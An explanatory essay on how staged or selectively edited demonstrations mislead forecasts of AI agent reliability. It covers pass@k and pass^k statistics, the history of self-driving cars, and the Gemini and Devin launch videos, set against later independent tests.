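# Why polished demos mislead forecasts of AI agent reliability

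## How success is counted when an agent is run more than once

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a code editor or a database. Companies usually introduce a new agent with a public demonstration that they choose and present themselves. Someone forecasting what agents will do in ordinary use needs to know how often the agent succeeds, without help and over many attempts, at tasks that other people give it. A demonstration can be a poor guide to this, because an agent that completes a task once may fail at the same task an hour later. Researchers therefore run an agent repeatedly and count its successes, and the result depends greatly on how they count.

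Most current agents are built around a language model, a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The software around the model, called the scaffold, gives it tools and runs it in a loop. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes a loop in which the model writes output, the scaffold interprets it as an action such as a database query, the tool returns a result, and the scaffold adds that result to the model's next input. A trial, or run, is one complete attempt at one task from a fresh start.

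Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a score measures the model and the scaffold together. Changing the scaffold can change the score a lot. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 reported problems in public software projects. The model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the problems in one scaffold and 34.9% in another.

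### Why two runs differ

The most direct cause is sampling. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. In a toy example from Hydari and Iqbal, a customer support agent facing a refund request has a 64% chance of looking up the order first, 20% of escalating the case, 14% of asking a clarifying question and 2% of refusing. So in about one run in three, the agent doesn't start by looking up the order. A different first action brings back a different result, so the agent then has different information to work from.

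A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Runs can differ even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the likeliest token. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. According to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the order changes mainly because servers process many users' requests in batches. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, and it affects how the hardware splits up the sums. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the software picks.

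The company sent one model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, but then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With modified software that always adds numbers in the same order, all 1,000 responses were identical throughout, though in a separate speed test the modified software took 42 seconds to do a job that normally took 26. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the graphics chips can also change a model's answers.

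A small difference in wording, such as "Queens" instead of "New York City", hardly matters in a chatbot's answer, but it can decide whether an agent succeeds. Bjarnason and colleagues show two runs of one agent at temperature 0 on a task from the web framework Django. The runs were identical for the first 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file whose location it had assumed, put its change in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and succeeded.

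Some of the variation between runs comes from outside the model. Webpages and databases change, and services time out. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes tests that varied only the computing resources available to an agent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with the loosest resource limits than with the tightest. Anthropic's engineers have also seen pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because of server traffic, though they have not measured this properly.

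Removing the randomness from the model only partly fixes the variation between runs. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, tried it with three smaller models on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, using temperature 0 and a fixed order for the model's additions. Two of the models then solved more tasks in all three runs, and the third solved fewer. All three models still solved some tasks in some runs but not in others. Cosmetic changes to the screen also cut the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved in all three runs, from 61% to 56%.

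The wording of the instructions mattered more than either. When the researchers rewrote them to spell out what counted as success, the same share for an agent built on GPT-5 rose from 45% to 58%. I expect this effect to make agents look better in demonstrations in particular, because whoever makes a demonstration writes the instructions and knows what the agent needs to be told.

A genuine, unaided demonstration proves only that the agent's chance of success on that task, in that set-up, is above zero. The video would look the same whether that chance was 5% or 95%.

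### pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

Each task has its own success rate for a given agent. The average of these rates over a set of tasks is pass@1, the chance that a single trial succeeds. Two other measures describe what happens over several trials:

- pass@k is the chance that at least one of k trials at a task succeeds, averaged over tasks.
- pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k trials at a task succeed, averaged over tasks.

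Pass@k and pass^k are equal at k = 1. As k grows, pass@k rises or stays level, while pass^k falls or stays level.

The first measure comes from research on code generation. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, credit it to Kulal and colleagues (2019) and gave it the form most researchers now use. They tested OpenAI's Codex models on 164 short programming problems, each with automatic tests. One version solved 37.7% of the problems with a single attempt at each, and 77.5% when it had 100 attempts at each and only one had to be correct.

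That higher figure is useful only to someone with a checker, meaning a test, proof assistant or person that can tell correct results from wrong ones. When the researchers instead picked the attempt with the highest average probability per token according to the model, the score was 44.5%.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for a different kind of work. The benchmark simulates customer service, where a customer whose refund goes wrong isn't helped by nine other attempts that might have gone right. Pass^k is meant to measure reliability, which is how dependably an agent succeeds when it repeats the same or similar work under ordinary conditions.

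Nobody observes these chances directly, so testers estimate them from a limited number of trials. Suppose an agent makes n trials at a task and succeeds in c of them. Write C(a,b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a, counting it as zero when b is larger than a. There are C(n,k) ways to pick k of the n trials. Of these groups, C(n−c,k) contain only failures and C(c,k) contain only successes. This gives the two estimators:

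pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n−c,k) / C(n,k)

pass^k ≈ C(c,k) / C(n,k)

Testers then average the results over all tasks. Both estimators are unbiased, meaning they are correct on average over many repetitions of the whole test. This is because every group of k different trials is a fair sample of k trials.

*Pass@k vs Pass^k* (2025), an explainer for developers, gives a shortcut formula for pass^k: (c/n)^k, the measured success rate raised to the power k. The shortcut makes little difference when there are many trials and k is small. In the explainer's example, with 70 successes in 100 trials and k = 3, the shortcut gives 34.3% and the estimator gives 33.9%.

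With few trials, the estimator and the shortcut give very different results. Suppose an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 trials and k = 8. There are 45 ways to choose eight trials from ten, and only one includes all eight successes, so the estimator gives 1/45, or 2.2%. The shortcut gives 0.8⁸, or 16.8%.

The 2.2% estimate can be far from the agent's real pass^8. If the agent's real success rate on the task is 80%, its real pass^8 is 16.8%, which the shortcut matches only because the ten trials happened to show exactly eight successes. Over many batches of ten trials from this agent, the shortcut averages 28.7%, because lucky batches raise it more than unlucky ones lower it. The estimator averages the correct 16.8%.

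Ten trials per task are too few to estimate pass^8 precisely. With n = 10 and k = 8, the estimator can only return 0%, 2.2%, 20% or 100% for a task. If an agent succeeds in eight of ten trials, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 44% to 97%, which corresponds to a pass^8 between about 0.2% and about 82%.

Averaging over many tasks reduces the variation in an agent's score between runs but doesn't eliminate it. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their agents ten times over all 500 tasks, and the gap between an agent's best and worst overall scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. They calculated that detecting a real improvement of 2 points typically takes about 9 runs per agent, and detecting an improvement of 1 point takes 36.

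### What an average leaves out

Two agents can have the same pass@1 of 60% but different results over eight trials. If an agent has a 60% chance of success on every task, its pass@8 is 1 − 0.4⁸, or 99.9%, and its pass^8 is 0.6⁸, or 1.7%. If an agent always succeeds on 60% of the tasks and never succeeds on the rest, its pass@8 and pass^8 are both 60%.

The average alone does not distinguish these agents, but they need to be used differently. The second agent either always succeeds or always fails at a given task, so its owner can find out which tasks it handles and give it only those. The first agent's owner cannot do this and has to check every result.

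Real agents fall in between. The table compares one agent that Bjarnason and colleagues measured, built on the model DeepSWE-preview, with two hypothetical agents that have the same average.

| Agent | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same chance on every task | 34.4% | 87.9% | 0.5% |
| DeepSWE-preview, as measured | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Always or never succeeds | 34.4% | 34.4% | 34.4% |

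On individual tasks, the measured agent is much closer to always succeeding or always failing than its average success rate suggests. Raising that average to the fifth power gives a pass^5 of 0.5%, about one-thirtieth of the measured value. A forecaster who knows only pass@1 therefore shouldn't compute pass^k from it.

Agents still succeed at least once on many more tasks than they complete every time. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran an agent built on GPT-5 ten times on OSWorld. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks and all ten times on about 36%. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, includes a similar test of a mid-range model, which the researchers picked because they expected it to be unreliable. The model passed 15 of the 32 test cases in all five runs, failed one in all five, and had mixed results on the other 16.

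### Selection

When an agent's results are mixed, its maker can select which tasks, trials or results the public sees. A maker who films k takes of a task and shows the best one is displaying pass@k, but the audience is likely to take it for pass@1. With enough takes, even an unreliable agent will probably succeed at least once. Brooker (2026), in *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*, gives the example of a twenty-sided die that "succeeds" when it lands on 20, which has a success rate of 5% but a pass@100 of 99.4%. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 out of 1 on an expense claim in one run and 0.10 in another. Its best run equalled the best run of Claude Opus, so films of those two runs would have made the agents look equally good. A maker can also select among tasks. Trying twenty different tasks once each, with a 5% chance of success on every one,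 gives a 64% chance of at least one success to show. Viewers rarely learn how many takes or tasks there were.

### How many clean trials a claim needs

Suppose instead that a tester reports every trial and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for f gives the highest failure rate compatible with that record at 95% confidence. Unless n is small, the answer is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

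Supporting a claim of 99% reliability with 95% confidence takes about 300 trials without a failure. Ten clean trials still leave room for a failure rate of up to 26% (calculated exactly, because the 3/n approximation is a little too high for so few trials). One clean trial leaves room for a failure rate of up to 95%. A single demo is no stronger evidence than that, and it is weaker if the maker filmed more than one take.

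The rule assumes that the trials are independent and that they resemble the work the agent will do. Three hundred trials of one task put a limit on the failure rate for that task only. To support a claim about customer requests, the tester needs 300 requests drawn at random from the ones customers actually send. Trials run back to back on one server may also all succeed because of the same favorable conditions, which is one reason Anthropic recommends spreading runs over several times and days. The figure of 300 also assumes no failures. A tester who wants to allow for one and still support the claim of 99% needs about 470 trials.

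## Self-driving cars, from demonstration to dependable service

Self-driving cars provide the longest record of forecasts made from demonstrations. Like a software agent, a self-driving car has to complete a long chain of steps without help. Engineers have been demonstrating successful rides since the 1980s, and some of those rides eventually led to paid services, so we can measure how long that took.

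### Tesla's video and Musk's forecasts

In October 2016 Tesla released a video of a Model X driving itself through city streets, suburbs and a highway. A caption stated that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, tweeted that the car drove with "no human input at all".

Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, described the filming of the company's 2016 self-driving video in a July 2022 deposition. His testimony indicated that Tesla had staged the video to show abilities the system did not have, such as stopping at a red light, according to Reuters' *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies* (2023). Tesla used 3D mapping on a predetermined route (*Tesla engineer testifies that 2016 video promoting self-driving was faked*). Elluswamy also testified that drivers took over during test runs.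 The car made mistakes on those runs and crashed into a fence (Fortune, 2023). Elluswamy said the aim was "to portray what was possible to build into the system", not what customers could get in 2016.

Tesla chose the route for its demo, prepared the car in a way that no customer could, and left out the failed runs. It did eventually build the kind of system the demo showed, but that took about nine years, much longer than Musk had forecast.

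| Date | Musk's forecast | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2016 | A Tesla drives from Los Angeles to New York without a single touch by the end of 2017 | No such drive by the deadline |
| April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | No robotaxi service until June 2025 |
| January 2021 | Cars drive more reliably than humans in 2021 | Drivers still had to supervise |
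| January 2025 | Paid, unsupervised rides in Austin in June 2025 | Rides began on June 22, with a safety monitor in the passenger seat |
| July 2025 | Robotaxis for probably half the US population by the end of 2025 | Service in Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area only, with Tesla staff on board |
| January 2026 | Robotaxis in dozens of major cities by the end of 2026 | Eight metropolitan areas without a monitor by November 2026 |

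From 2016 to 2023, Musk repeatedly predicted that full autonomy was no more than about two years away. The forecasts for 2025 were more accurate, at least about the start date in Austin, but they still overestimated how widely Tesla could operate and how soon it could remove staff from the cars.

Musk knew that reliability was the hard part. In May 2017 he said nobody should be comfortable sleeping in a car that crashes one time in a thousand, but he still expected people to be able to sleep at the wheel in about two years.

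### From one ride in Austin to a service

In October 2015 Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode alone through Austin in a Google prototype that had no steering wheel or pedals. This was much stronger evidence than Tesla's video because nobody in the car could have taken over, but a single ride couldn't establish how reliable the car was.

Google's project became the company Waymo, which opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. The service expanded to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a limited scale, Austin in 2024. The lag between demonstration and service therefore depends on what counts as service.

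| Demonstration | Service | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google's ride in Austin, October 2015 | Waymo's public driverless rides in Phoenix, 2020 | About 5 years |
| Google's ride in Austin, October 2015 | Waymo's limited operation in Austin, 2024 | About 9 years |
| Tesla's video, October 2016 | Tesla's paid rides in Austin with a monitor, June 2025 | 8 years 8 months |
| Tesla's video, October 2016 | Tesla's first rides in Austin without a monitor, January 2026 | 9 years 3 months |

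The wait for a public service also depends on which demonstration is used as the starting point. It was 34 years if counted from a self-driving truck that Carnegie Mellon University showed in 1986. These figures include only companies that established a lasting service, so they leave out cases like Cruise, whose robotaxis carried passengers in San Francisco before General Motors stopped funding them in 2024. A forecaster who uses five to nine years as a guide should also allow for convincing demonstrations that never lead to a lasting service.

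### The record in 2026

Waymo now operates on a large scale. Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026) reported service in 14 cities in September, and Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* put the fleet at roughly 4,000 cars in October. In California alone, Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, according to state data in Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026).

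By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. It publishes its crash rates next to estimated rates for human drivers on similar streets in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

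The last row is based on about 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo did the analysis itself, and the comparison excludes freeways and includes almost no driving in snow.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body that insurers fund, provides some independent support. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. After the researchers removed duplicate reports and incidents too minor for a person to report to the police, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes, which is very close to Waymo's own figure. The overall result varied widely by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

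Tesla's record is much shorter and harder to judge. Compton's *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company claimed more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents". If "notable" means that someone was hurt, the relevant comparison is with injury crashes. At the human rate in Waymo's table, an average driver would have about 1.4 of these over that distance, and a 24% chance of having none. Tesla's claim is therefore encouraging but weak evidence, even if its definition of "notable" is fair.

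Later reports were less favorable. Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel, was in eight crashes in roughly its first two months of service, according to Loynds (2026) in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026), a critic of the company, uses federal crash reports to argue that robotaxi crashes have been rising faster than miles driven. But a crash count means little without the distance driven and the severity of each crash. US rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, and IIHS found that only Waymo volunteered its driverless mileage. Tesla has since announced some mileage totals, but its data are less detailed than Waymo's.

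### Why driving needs so many miles

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show they are as safe as human drivers. The calculation uses the same reasoning as the rule of three, with miles in place of trials.

If F is the human death rate per mile, a tester who wants 95% confidence needs n miles without a death:

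n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F)

*The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* uses a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so F is 0.0000000109 and the formula gives about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would cover 21.9 million miles a year, so it would need about twelve and a half years to drive that far.

That figure assumes no deaths during the test. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, rather than only setting an upper limit on it, would require recording about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

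A single ride provides almost no evidence about an event this rare. A car that killed someone every 100 miles on average would still complete about 90% of ten-mile rides without a death, and any of those rides could be used in a promotional video.

More common failures take less driving to measure. Human drivers caused 77 injuries per 100 million miles in 2013, and a self-driving fleet would need about 3.9 million miles without an injury to show that its rate was no higher. In early 2016 no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles, so none could have shown this from test drives. Waymo now has enough data to establish how its injury rate compares with that of human drivers on the streets where it operates, but not its death rate. Its 271.3 million miles are close to the RAND figure, but that figure assumes no deaths, and Waymo states that it has not driven far enough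 to detect a significant difference in fatal crashes.

The calculation also treats all miles alike. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. A company that tested mostly in Phoenix would look safer than one that tested in San Francisco, even if their cars were equally safe.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence before cars go on sale. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) goes a little further and says it may be impossible to gauge safety accurately until a great many driverless cars are on the road. Companies therefore look for other evidence. Waymo, for example, simulated real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and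 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are useful, but they depend on how realistic the simulation is.

### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he explained the long wait as a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one nine, while a success rate of 99% has two and 99.9% has three. Karpathy claimed that each further nine takes about as much work as the last. He guessed that Tesla gained two or three nines during his five years there, with more to go.

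If he is right, progress becomes harder to see as it continues. Going from 90% to 99% reliability prevents nine failures in every hundred rides, which passengers will notice. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% takes just as much work but prevents only nine failures in every ten thousand rides, too small a difference for any video to show.

The number of nines that driving needs depends on the kind of failure. The IIHS figures imply that human drivers have a crash serious enough to report to the police about once every 250,000 miles, or once in 25,000 ten-mile rides. Matching that rate takes between four and five nines per ride, and matching the human death rate takes almost seven. A developer who started with a demonstration that works 90% of the time and added a nine about every two years, Karpathy's rough pace, would need about seven years to match humans on crashes. That fits the lags in the table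 above, but it is weak confirmation because nobody measured the starting point and Karpathy was guessing at the pace.

Each additional nine of reliability may also take more work than the last, because engineers have to find failures before they can fix them. Finding ten examples of a failure that happens once in a thousand rides takes about 10,000 rides, and finding ten examples of a one-in-a-million failure takes about 10 million. The number of rides needed thus grows tenfold with each nine, unless simulation can supply the failures. A company with a fast-growing fleet can keep up for a while, but later nines may take a small company much longer than earlier ones.

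Karpathy also argued that self-driving was nowhere near finished, because even Waymo had very few cars and they weren't economical. Waymo has grown since then, but Hubbard notes that its cars drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger, so even a reliable service can be expensive to run.

### How far software agents resemble cars

Karpathy applies the same argument to software agents, except in casual programming, where little depends on the result. He considers the comparison fair for serious software because a single mistake can expose the personal data of millions of people. The analogy is useful, but I think most forecasts based on it would underestimate how quickly software agents will become reliable.

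The biggest difference between self-driving cars and software agents is that many software tasks allow another try. A car gets one attempt at each intersection, while a coding agent can run the tests, see that they fail and start again. Suppose an agent is right 60% of the time, and a checker accepts every correct result and 5% of the wrong ones. If the agent keeps trying until the checker accepts something, about 97% of the accepted results will be correct, even though the agent itself hasn't improved. Reaching 99.9% would require a checker that accepts only about 0.15% of wrong results, so further gains depend on the quality of the checker. The example also assumes that the agent has the same chance of success on every task. In practice, it fails some tasks every time, and retrying those only gives the checker more chances to accept a wrong answer.

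Many software errors are also reversible. A company can discard a bad draft or restore an earlier version of a program, losing only some time. For work like this, 90% or even 60% reliability may be good enough to be worth paying for, so the wait between a convincing demonstration and a useful product could be short. Sending a payment, deleting the only copy of a database and publishing a password are closer to driving because they are harder to undo. An agent that does both kinds of work needs a separate forecast for each.

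Developers can also test and update software agents much faster than cars. A company can run thousands of trials in parallel on rented computers, without buying cars or asking a city for permission, and a new version can reach every customer on the same day. But an update can make the old evidence out of date. Waymo pools crashes from all its software releases because each release alone has too few miles for firm conclusions. Anyone who pools an agent's results this way assumes that the new version is at least as reliable as the old one, but the Devstral-2 results show how much a change of scaffold alone can matter.

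Self-driving cars have had a narrower job than many software agents. Waymo offers one kind of service in areas it chooses, and its cars can request guidance from a remote human when a situation is confusing. It added cities over several years as it gained experience. Companies often sell software agents for whatever the customer needs. An agent that handles only refunds for one shop is closer to a robotaxi in Phoenix, and its owner could restrict it, measure it and expand its work as gradually. A general office assistant is more like a car that has to drive anywhere in the world from its first day, so a successful demonstration on one task leaves most of its work untested.

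## Two launch videos, Google's Gemini and Cognition's Devin

Software companies also launch products with films. In December 2023 Google released one of the best-known films about AI, for Gemini, a family of models that can interpret images and sound as well as text. In March 2024 the start-up Cognition released another to introduce Devin, a coding agent, with examples that included a paid freelance job. Both companies published enough detail to compare the films with what the systems did. There are also outside tests of Devin and almost two years of records from real software projects.

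### The Gemini film

Google's video, "Hands-on with Gemini", appears to show a person chatting with the model, which watches through a camera and answers aloud almost at once. The person draws a squiggle that gradually becomes a duck, and the model comments on each new line. It also follows a ball hidden under a cup and plays a guessing game with a map.

Google told Bloomberg that it had taken still images from the footage and typed prompts to go with them, according to The Decoder's *Gemini co-lead Oriol Vinyals addresses criticism of Google Deepmind's staged multimodal demo* (2023). Google added the narration afterwards. The film's description disclosed that Google had cut the delays and shortened the answers, but not that it had used still images and typed prompts.

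Google itself published many of the prompts on December 6 in *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), a post for developers by one of its creative directors. The prompts gave the model a lot of help. Given only a photograph of a fist, the model described a person knocking on a wooden door. It recognized rock, paper, scissors after Google put three hand positions into one image and added "Hint: it's a game."

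The cup game had even more preparation. Google numbered the cups and wrote out the ball's position as a list, such as "empty, empty, ball". It then showed the model two example swaps, each with the correct new list, and asked for the list after a third. The model got it right, but extending a written pattern is much easier than following someone's hands on video. Chen mentioned that the model sometimes failed, particularly when someone swapped two empty cups. The post doesn't include a success rate, so readers can't tell whether the model failed one time in twenty or half the time.

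Oriol Vinyals, a co-lead of the Gemini project, then posted a recording of the model responding to images and typed text. The model took four or five seconds to answer, according to Android Authority. A forecaster who relied on the launch video would have been right that Gemini could interpret pictures, but wrong about its speed, its handling of live video and speech, and how much help it needed.

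### Devin and the Upwork job

Cognition's launch post, *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024), described an agent with its own command line, code editor and browser that could carry out engineering work "requiring thousands of decisions". It gave seven examples of Devin at work, all successful.

The post also reported Devin's score on SWE-bench, the larger benchmark from which SWE-bench Verified comes. SWE-bench has 2,294 problems reported in popular Python projects, and an agent solves one if the project's tests pass after its change. Devin solved 13.86%, while the best earlier system had solved 1.96%, or 4.80% when testers told it which files to edit.

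Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) explains how the company got this figure. It chose 570 problems at random, gave Devin only the description and the code, and stopped each run after 45 minutes. Devin solved 79 of them, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 17%. Cognition published the code changes and discussed some failures. In one, Devin edited the wrong part of an algebra library, and in another it made the right kind of change in several files but missed two. In a separate experiment on 100 problems, Cognition also gave Devin the final tests, and it solved 23%.

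This was a large advance, and the measurement was careful for a launch. Devin still failed at about six problems in seven, which nobody could have guessed from the seven examples.

The example that caused the most trouble involved Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. Wu wrote that Cognition had given Devin "real jobs on Upwork and it could do those too". In April 2024 Carl Brown, a programmer with a YouTube channel called Internet of Bugs (2024), went through Cognition's Upwork video frame by frame. The video's description invited viewers to watch Devin "make money taking on messy Upwork tasks". Brown called this a lie because the video did not show Devin completing the job or getting paid.

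The client wanted detailed instructions for running existing computer-vision models on a rented Amazon server. According to 80 Level's *"First AI Software Engineer" Creators Are Accused of Lying*, Cognition gave Devin only the first sentence of the advertisement, which mentioned the models but not the instructions, and told it to "figure it out". Devin did run a model and write a report on the output, but that wasn't the job the client had advertised.

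Some of the work was also less impressive than it looked. Devin found and fixed an error on screen, but the error was in a file that Devin had created. Brown argued that Devin only needed to run a command from the project's instructions. He reproduced Devin's result in about 36 minutes and estimated that Devin had taken at least six hours, perhaps more than a day. The comparison is a little unfair to Devin, since Brown had already studied the video, and a slow agent can still be useful if it needs little attention. But viewers could not judge Devin's speed from the edited video.

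### Answer.AI's twenty tasks

Cognition made Devin generally available in December 2024, so outsiders could choose the tasks themselves. The fullest early test is *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, by Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025) of the research lab Answer.AI. They gave Devin 20 tasks over a month. It succeeded at 3 and failed at 14, and they judged the other 3 inconclusive.

| Type | Task | Result | What happened |
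| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New project | Copy data from Notion to Google Sheets | Success | Devin wrote a working script and guided the user through the set-up |
| New project | Track the positions of planets | Success | It worked, with instructions sent from a phone |
| New project | Put several apps in one Railway deployment | Inconclusive | Railway doesn't allow this, but Devin kept trying for over a day |
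| New project | Create test data and upload it to Braintrust | Failure | Devin wrote overcomplicated code and got stuck on errors |
| New project | Connect two applications | Failure | The code was too tangled to use |
| New project | Collect an author's 25 latest papers | Failure | Devin got stuck reading the structure of web pages |
| New project | Build a minimal bulk-upload example | Failure | The example didn't work and had unnecessary extras |
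| New project | Match the visual themes of two design kits | Failure | Many themes matched badly, and the user couldn't follow the code |
| Research | Plan a Discord bot | Success | The plan was useful, though the code had mistakes |
| Research | Find a way to put accurate timestamps on summaries | Failure | Devin returned related but unhelpful material |
| Research | Make a minimal design theme | Failure | The page looked right, but the theme had no effect |
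| Existing code | Review a small program's security | Inconclusive | Devin found some real problems and invented others |
| Existing code | Improve a blog post | Failure | Devin didn't understand the software behind the site |
| Existing code | Suggest improvements to an app | Failure | The suggestions made no sense |
| Existing code | Find out why a login key wasn't working | Inconclusive | Devin looked only at the script, but the cause was elsewhere |
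| Existing code | Connect a time-tracking app to Apple shortcuts | Failure | Devin couldn't work with the project's tools |
| Existing code | Move a project to nbdev | Failure | Devin couldn't manage the basic set-up |
| Existing code | Add a styling package to an app | Failure | Devin couldn't work with an nbdev project |
| Existing code | Detect conflicts between user input and a database | Failure | The user gave up after several hours and wrote it in 90 minutes |
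| Existing code | Turn a gallery of examples into text files for AI models | Failure | The format was wrong, and Devin added unneeded software |

Devin succeeded at its first two tasks, so a video published at that point would have shown a perfect record. The team could not find a pattern that predicted which later tasks would succeed. Some failures might also have looked like successes on video. The design theme seemed fine until the user tried to change it, and the text files seemed complete until the user read them closely.

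Twenty tasks are too few to estimate Devin's success rate precisely. With 3 successes in 20 tasks, the 95% confidence interval is about 3% to 38%. If all three inconclusive tasks had been successes, the rate would have been 30%, with an interval from 12% to 54%. Devin had no successes in the nine tasks on existing code, but this could easily be chance. Three successes distributed at random among the 20 tasks would all fall outside those nine about 14% of the time.

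The tasks weren't a random sample of programming work either. Several involved nbdev, a tool for writing software in notebooks, or other specialized tools that Answer.AI relies on. One task was impossible. The testers also judged the results themselves, and they counted the Discord plan as a success despite its faulty code.

A second small test gave a similar result. In *Testing Devin* (2024), an engineer at Liquid AI gave Devin ten tasks on a chat application, at a cost of $212. Devin fully succeeded at the simplest task and partly succeeded at another. Across the two tests, Devin fully succeeded at 4 of 30 tasks, or 13%.

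That is close to Cognition's benchmark score of 13.86%. The match is partly luck, because the tasks were different and Cognition had months to improve Devin in between. Still, a forecaster in March 2024 who ignored the videos and used the benchmark score would have roughly predicted how often Devin would satisfy its first public users.

### How far Devin caught up

The Liquid AI engineer kept the subscription. *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025) recommends expecting Devin to do 30–50% of the work on a task and dividing large problems into smaller ones that are easier to test. An agent used this way can save time even if it rarely finishes a job alone.

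Most later evidence is about pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a project's maintainers can merge (accept) or close. In late 2025, Cognition reported in *Devin's 2025 Performance Review* that 67% of Devin's pull requests were merged, up from 34% a year earlier. Researchers and an independent tracker have counted pull requests in public projects.

| Source | Pull requests by Devin | Period | Merged |
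| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI Coding Agents* | 2,252 with a review or comment from someone else | December 2024 to July 2025 | 61.6% |
| Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* | 1,355 in popular Python projects | Up to November 2025 | 37.8% |
| Amplifying (2026) | 63,599 in public projects | June to August 2026 | 60.3% |
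| Amplifying's *Devin* (2026) | 83,590 in public projects | August to October 2026 | 70.4% |

The first two figures differ greatly although their periods overlap. One likely reason is that Pinna and colleagues counted only closed requests that had drawn a response from another person or program. A request closed without such a response would lower the rate only in the second study. The choice of projects also matters, since the second study covers only Python.

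The first study provides good evidence that Devin improved. Its merge rate rose from about 60% to 80% over 32 weeks, although the rate varied a lot from week to week and Devin's share of new features grew over the same period. Devin was still weak at fixing bugs. Maintainers merged 45.6% of its fixes, compared with 83.0% of those from OpenAI's Codex. In the Python study, Devin had the lowest merge rate of the five agents.

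A merge rate differs from the success rate that Answer.AI measured because it leaves out tasks where Devin never produced a pull request and includes changes that a person corrected first. Users also learn which tasks to give an agent, so the rate can rise even if the agent stays the same. Many merges involve little checking. Amplifying found no review record on GitHub for 86.9% of Devin's merged requests, and in a sample of 120 the median time to merge was 23 minutes. Some of the projects probably belong to the person who gave Devin the task, who may have tested the change privately or not at all.

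Cognition uses a stricter rule to estimate how much work Devin does. In its *Estimating the Productivity of an Autonomous AI Software Engineer*, a session that produced pull requests counts only if at least one was merged. This avoids crediting Devin with rejected work, but a customer who wants a success rate also needs to know how many sessions Cognition excluded.

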